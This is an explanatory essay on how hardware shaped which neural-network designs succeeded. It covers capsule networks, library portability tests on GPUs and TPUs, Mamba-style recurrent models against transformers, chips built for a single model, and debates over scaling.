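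Capsules might still have been worth pursuing if they learned to break an image into a hierarchy of objects and parts, as intended. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for this hierarchy in 121 versions of the original design and did not find it. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, the capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two capsules in the next layer on average, whatever the image showed. Only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. The correction signal shrank as it passed back through the layers, so many capsules stopped learning. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, found the same problems in a range of later capsule designs.

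The best capsule result on ImageNet that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find was 60.07% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the leading convolutional networks and transformers. That gap may partly reflect hardware, because a network that runs slowly on every available chip gets fewer experiments and less training. Hardware doesn't explain the results on the digit tests, where the networks were small enough to train fully and the routing still didn't do what its designers intended. Researchers also kept working on capsules despite the slow kernels, publishing at least eight alternative routing methods between 2018 and 2021.

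*SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) used artificial images with known parts to find out where capsules fail. The original capsule network needed more training images than a modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. When both received information about the parts directly, they learned equally well and from far fewer examples. The capsule network's main weakness was therefore in finding the parts, before routing begins, and routing gave it no advantage in assembling them. With at least two layers, a network based on attention, the transformer operation that compares all items in a set with one another, assembled parts with less than a tenth of the other methods' error. The aim behind capsules may well have been sound, but attention, which already suited the chips because it is mostly matrix multiplication, was better at assembling parts.

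Some researchers still use capsules for narrower tasks. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) cites good results in medical imaging and text classification, often with fewer weights than rival networks. Someone might have found a much better capsule design if experiments had taken less computing. But the capsule networks that people built were slower and less accurate than simpler networks, so they are a poor example of a better idea losing to a worse one, though they do show how much computing it can take to test an idea.

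### What the portability tests measured

Mince and colleagues tried to measure this problem across whole software libraries, mostly on a T4 GPU and a v3-8 TPU. PyTorch did worst on the TPU, where many of its functions failed and most of those they could time ran more than ten times slower than on the GPU.

In TensorFlow and JAX, over 60% of the failures occurred because nobody had written the operation for that chip, which is the problem Barham and Isard had with capsules. In PyTorch, over 30% involved a type of number that the chip did not support. About a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures on the TPU came from its lower numerical precision. A function that fails a strict test for that reason can still be accurate enough to train a neural network. Using a newer GPU made almost no difference, as failure rates on an A100 were within about one percentage point of those on the older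 T4.

The slowdowns are harder to interpret because most of the tests were very short and the timer covered everything that happened during the operation, including any compilation. TPU software compiles a program for a particular input size and has to recompile it when the size changes, which Mince and colleagues name as one cause of the delays. PyTorch's sorting function took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, a slowdown of more than 6,000 times. The TPU figure is an average of three runs, so it could have come from a single compilation of about 2.8 seconds followed by two almost instant runs. A longer test, a two-dimensional convolution, took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, only about 1.5 times as long.

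Compilation and other start-up costs therefore probably inflate many of the largest ratios. In a long training run, the computer compiles an operation once and may then use it millions of times. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from ordinary training in this way. The delays still matter to someone testing an idea who keeps changing the input sizes. Start-up time also cannot explain the functions that failed to run at all.

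### Networks with missing connections

Another test is Hooker's prediction that chips would catch up with networks that have had individual connections removed. Researchers usually remove connections by setting the smallest weights to zero. If the zeros follow no regular pattern, a GPU gains little from them, because it has to record where the remaining weights are and fetch scattered numbers from memory, which is much slower than multiplying full blocks. In 2020 Hooker noted that the first chips designed to help with this were already on sale.

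NVIDIA's A100 GPU has matrix circuits that can skip zeros, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and this at most doubles their speed. A network that has lost 90% of its connections at random gets no benefit unless someone rearranges it or prunes it again to fit the pattern. Even then, the circuits do half the original multiplications instead of a tenth. Unlike capsules, sparse networks had the backing of companies that wanted to cut their costs, but the A100 still supported only a regular form of sparsity that was easy to add to a matrix multiplication unit. It left the irregular form to software.

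### Lowering the cost of a new kernel

Barham and Isard wanted researchers to be able to write new operations in a general language, with a compiler that quickly produces adequate code and then improves it through a longer search. Progress was slow at first. *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022), written by a group of compiler developers, described machine-learning systems as "still stuck in a rut" despite heavy investment, largely because so many complicated steps separated the programmer from the chip. JAX was the most portable library in the tests by Mince and colleagues, but even so, 91.8% of its functions ran faster on the TPU, the chip JAX's developers had in mind.

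AI systems that write code could help by writing kernels for operations that a compiler can't handle, such as the capsule convolution that made Nair and Jiang's software hang. Kernels suit this approach because the researcher usually has a slow but correct version, so a program can automatically time each new attempt and check its output against that version. The saving would be greatest for ideas with few users, because nobody else has a reason to pay an expert to tune their kernels.

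A better kernel can also access memory less often. Nair and Jiang achieved this by merging two steps into one. But a better kernel cannot compensate for an algorithm that does little arithmetic or must run its steps in sequence. Researchers with such an algorithm have to change it or wait for a different chip.

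## Transformers, recurrent rivals and chips built for one design

Designers of recurrent networks faced the same problem as the capsule researchers, and they changed their algorithm until it ran well on GPUs. Researchers can therefore compare these networks with the transformer to check how much of the transformer's success came from suiting the hardware.

### Why classic recurrent networks train slowly

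A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and carries forward a summary, its state. In a classic recurrent network, the state after token t is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ),

where xₜ represents the token, W and U are tables of learned numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The chip cannot start step 1,000 until it has finished step 999. Researchers can train on many texts side by side, which makes each step larger, but the steps still have to run in order.

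A transformer doesn't carry a state from one position to the next, so during training, when the whole text is available, the chip can work on every position at once. The network computes three lists of numbers for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a score for every pair of positions, turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Scoring and averaging are both multiplications of large matrices, which a GPU does fast. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs but only doubles the work of a recurrent network, so on long texts the transformer does more arithmetic, though of a kind that suits the GPU.

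The GPU favoured transformers mainly in training. This advantage disappears when a model generates text, because each new token then depends on the previous one in both transformers and recurrent models. The transformer also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For models with about a billion weights and a text of 8,000 tokens, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) puts this store at 256 mebibytes, compared with 13.4 mebibytes for the state of a modern recurrent model.

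### Fitting recurrence to the GPU

State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, remove the tanh between steps. In the simplest case, with a state of one number, each step is hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where bₜ comes from the token. Two steps then combine into

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂),

which has the same form as a single step. A chip can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. It reaches the final state of a 1,024-token text in 10 rounds instead of 1,024. With a tanh between the steps, this merging is impossible.

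Early state-space models treated every token alike, which worked poorly for text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the model's parameters depend on the current token, so the model could remember a name and ignore an "um". This ruled out the shortcut that had made the earlier models fast. A simple program would also have had to store, in the GPU's main memory, a state many times larger than the input. They wrote a kernel that loads the parameters into the chip's small, fast memory, runs the recurrence there and writes back only the outputs. On an A100, it was up to three times faster than previous methods. In tests with up to about 1.3 billion weights, Mamba was the first model without attention to match a strong transformer recipe, and it generated text about five times faster than transformers of similar size.

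Two other recurrent designs, RWKV and RetNet, lack full results for 8,000-token texts in the same tests. They had no efficient implementation, so they ran out of memory or needed an unrealistic amount of computation.

Mamba still did not use the GPU's matrix circuits. The developers' blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* gives the speeds.

| GPU | Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | Other arithmetic, 32-bit | Ratio |
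|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 teraflops | 19 teraflops | about 16 |
| H100 | 989 teraflops | 67 teraflops | about 15 |

A teraflop is a trillion operations a second. Part of the gap comes from the lower precision of the matrix figures.

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) restricted Mamba's recurrence so that it could use these circuits. Mamba can fade different parts of its state at different rates, while the restricted version, Mamba-2, applies one rate to a whole block of the state at each step. With this restriction, a program can process a text as follows.

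1. It cuts the text into chunks and compares all pairs of positions within each chunk, much as a transformer does.
2. It calculates the state that each chunk would leave behind if nothing came before it.
3. It passes these states from chunk to chunk, which takes about a hundredth as many steps as going through the tokens.
4. It adds the effect of the earlier chunks to the output at each position.

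Only the third step of Mamba-2's algorithm is not mainly matrix multiplication. The algorithm ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's kernel and allowed a state at least eight times larger with little slowdown. It became faster than a highly tuned attention kernel at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. A whole Mamba-2 model could still train more slowly than a transformer on short texts, because half of a transformer's layers are plain matrix multiplications without attention.

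Dao and Gu described Mamba-2's loss of expressive power as slight. But two years later they co-wrote *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which says that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for training speed and does worse than the original Mamba when the two need the same resources to run.

Mamba-2 also leaves most of the GPU idle when it generates text. *ReplaySSM* (2026) calculates that it does 0.63 to 1.25 operations per byte, depending on precision, while an H100 needs about 295 to stay busy. Serving many users together does not help, because each text has its own state. To use more of this idle capacity, Lahoti and colleagues turned the state update into a small matrix multiplication. The model then does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time during generation. At 1.5 billion weights, its average accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, but the training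 kernels take about twice as long.

Transformers also had a long lead in software. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* says that researchers and large companies had spent seven years optimising them. One result is that a transformer split across several GPUs needs only one exchange of data per attention layer, while Mamba needed two per layer. Dao and Gu estimated that communication can already take 10% to 20% of the time in large training runs, so they designed Mamba-2 to need only one exchange per layer.

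### Comparisons at equal arithmetic

Bae and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained models of about a billion weights, using the same total number of calculations for each. The recurrent layers are Mamba-2. One mixed model alternates between the two kinds of layer, and the other also runs both side by side within some layers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last two columns give scores after further training on a summarisation task and a set of trivia questions.

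| Model | Training tokens | Loss | Average accuracy | Summaries | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60 billion | 2.750 | 52.0% | 20.6 | 51.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 73 billion | 2.736 | 53.5% | 13.1 | 36.5 |
| Mixed, alternating layers | 73 billion | 2.716 | 54.0% | 19.6 | 51.7 |
| Mixed, side by side | 72 billion | 2.709 | 54.9% | 20.8 | 51.0 |

The recurrent model predicted text slightly better than the transformer, partly because it needs less arithmetic per token and so could be trained on more text. When both were trained on the same 60 billion tokens, the recurrent model's loss was slightly higher. It also did much worse at summaries and trivia. Its fixed-size state cannot hold everything in a long document, while attention can look up any earlier token.

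Transformers have a different weakness, which Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested with short programs in *Olmo Hybrid*. Their transformer could retrieve one entry from a long list almost perfectly, but lost track of a variable that changed many times. A purely recurrent model could track the variable but struggled with retrieval. A model with both kinds of layer managed both tasks, as well as a third that combined them, at which the other two models failed.

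Merrill and colleagues then trained a mixed model with 7 billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size and training recipe. In three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers, attention covers only nearby tokens, and the team replaced these layers with recurrent ones. The mixed model needed 49% fewer tokens, and therefore 49% less arithmetic, to reach the same score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and 35% less to reach the same loss on web text. These figures come from a single pair of training runs. In smaller experiments, both the mixed and the purely recurrent models had lower loss than transformers at equal arithmetic. When the team projected the results to 10²² operations, the mixed model's loss was an estimated 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

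Mostly recurrent models seem to need only a few attention layers. In 2024 Dao and Gu found that a 48-layer model with six attention layers and the rest recurrent predicted text better than one made entirely of either kind. Several developers have adopted this mixture in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4.0. Because recurrent layers are weak at recall, Lahoti and colleagues expect them to appear mostly in mixed models.

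These results count against the idea that the pure transformer is the best design for a given amount of arithmetic, but they don't show that the recurrent networks it replaced were a better idea. The recurrent models that now match it depend on methods from 2023 and later, and none of these comparisons includes a classic recurrent network. The transformer's strength in recall also has nothing to do with chip speed, and the best models in the tests still use attention. The evidence suggests that researchers found a better mixture of attention and recurrence several years later than they could have, because most of the effort went into the design that already ran well.

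The comparisons are also limited to models that can process a text in parallel during training. Recurrent models whose steps a chip cannot merge, such as those with a tanh between steps, remain too slow to test at this size, so these results don't show how good they would be.

### Chips for a single design

Some companies have designed chips for a single architecture instead of adding matrix circuits to a general chip. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Leaving out the circuits that make a GPU programmable allowed Etched to fit more arithmetic units on the chip. The company forecast that eight Sohu chips would generate over 500,000 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, about 20 times as many as eight H100s. It said that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks.

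Another start-up, Taalas, builds the weights of one model into the circuits, which removes a bottleneck that limits every GPU. To generate a token for a single user, a GPU normally has to read all the weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each occupies 16 gigabytes, so NVIDIA's Rubin, which moves 19.2 terabytes a second, could read it at most about 1,200 times a second. In February 2026 Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second from a chip containing Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison somewhat favors Taalas, because its chip stores the weights at lower precision and a GPU can serve many users each time it reads them.

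The buyer of such a chip cannot replace its model with a better one. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the model was already well behind the best when the chip appeared. Taalas says it can turn a finished model into a chip in about two months, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. A transformer-only chip should stay useful for longer, although the spread of mixed models makes it a riskier purchase than it seemed in 2024. Gu and Dao could not have developed Mamba on either kind of chip, because they needed a GPU that would run a kernel nobody had planned for.

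### One shared platform or many

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out both sides of this choice on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers. In favour of a single platform, they note that improvements accumulate when everyone works on the same kind of machine. Anyone who can rewrite a problem as a series of matrix multiplications, as Dao and Gu did with Mamba-2, immediately benefits from decades of work on compilers and chips. Ideas may also compete more fairly on a standard machine. Sutton's view in "The Bitter Lesson" is that deep learning won simply because it made the best use of more computation.

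Their objection is that nobody uses a different kind of hardware because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it. A standard machine allows a fair comparison only among ideas that can run on it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg add that nobody has shown that every part of intelligence can be reduced to matrix multiplication, and that a field that relies on one method can stall if that method reaches a limit. They also argue that algorithms can matter as much as chips. By their estimate, hardware became about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020, and a single data structure for finding nearby points achieved a similar speedup. But the data structure helps with only one type of problem, while faster chips helped with nearly all types.

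They recommend a middle course of making successful accelerators more general and easier to program. They cite the GPU as a precedent, since NVIDIA made its graphics chips programmable before neural networks needed it. They also praise YouTube's video chip, whose designers built in only the compute-heavy steps that rarely change. By this standard, matrix multiplication belongs in the circuits but a particular model does not. They admit that this route is the hardest, because designers have to add flexibility before anyone has a use for it, and suggest that AI could search for chips and algorithms that work well together. The Mamba papers support the case for programmable chips, because GPUs let a small team test a new kind of recurrence without building a chip.

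More radical proposals would use the physical behaviour of circuits to do the calculation. In one kind of analog chip, the strength of each electrical connection represents a weight. A voltage across the connection produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by that strength, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights from memory, though noise in the circuits limits its precision. Hooker listed such chips in 2020 among the risky directions that need patient funding. They would not necessarily help unusual ideas, because the operation they perform so efficiently is again matrix multiplication. Other proposed chips would use the random fluctuations in a circuit to draw samples from a probability distribution. This would favour a different family of algorithms, but such a chip needs users before it can get the software and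 investment that GPUs already have.

### A ladder to the moon

In 2020, Hooker argued for exploring other hardware partly because she doubted scaling, which means making neural networks larger and training them on more data. She compared trying to reach human intelligence with deep networks to building "a ladder to the moon". She pointed out that one image network had 41.1 million weights, nearly twice its predecessor's 21.8 million, but was only slightly more accurate, with its score rising from 78.8% to 80%. Training the language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. The brain needs little power and learns from far fewer labelled examples than deep networks do.

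Deep networks have kept improving for much longer than Hooker's examples implied. By December 2026, systems based on them had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hooker was right that returns diminish. In the formula that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their transformers, each doubling of the number of weights removes about 16% of what remains of the part of the loss that depends on size. But small improvements in loss went along with large gains in what the models could do. Larger networks contributed to these gains, as did better training methods and data. Hooker had also said that she was trying to persuade readers only that deep networks might not be the only path, not that they were the wrong one.

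Deep networks have received most of the money, chips and talent, so their success does not show how well another approach would have done with the same support. Plain neural networks, for instance, produced poor results before GPUs and much better ones later. Still, a neglected idea is not necessarily better, and most ideas that get too little computing power would probably have failed anyway. Mamba is unusual because its developers found a way to run it on existing chips, so researchers could test it against the transformer.

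Hooker still doubts that larger models are the best way forward. In 2025 she left the AI company Cohere, where she had led a research laboratory, and co-founded Adaption Labs to work on systems that continue to learn as people use them. In an essay that year on what she called the slow death of scaling, she argued that extra training computation was becoming a less reliable way to improve models, and that smaller models often outperform much larger ones. Merrill and colleagues' results fit part of this argument, because a change of design saved them almost half the computation, although they still needed about 6 trillion tokens of training on GPUs to measure the saving.
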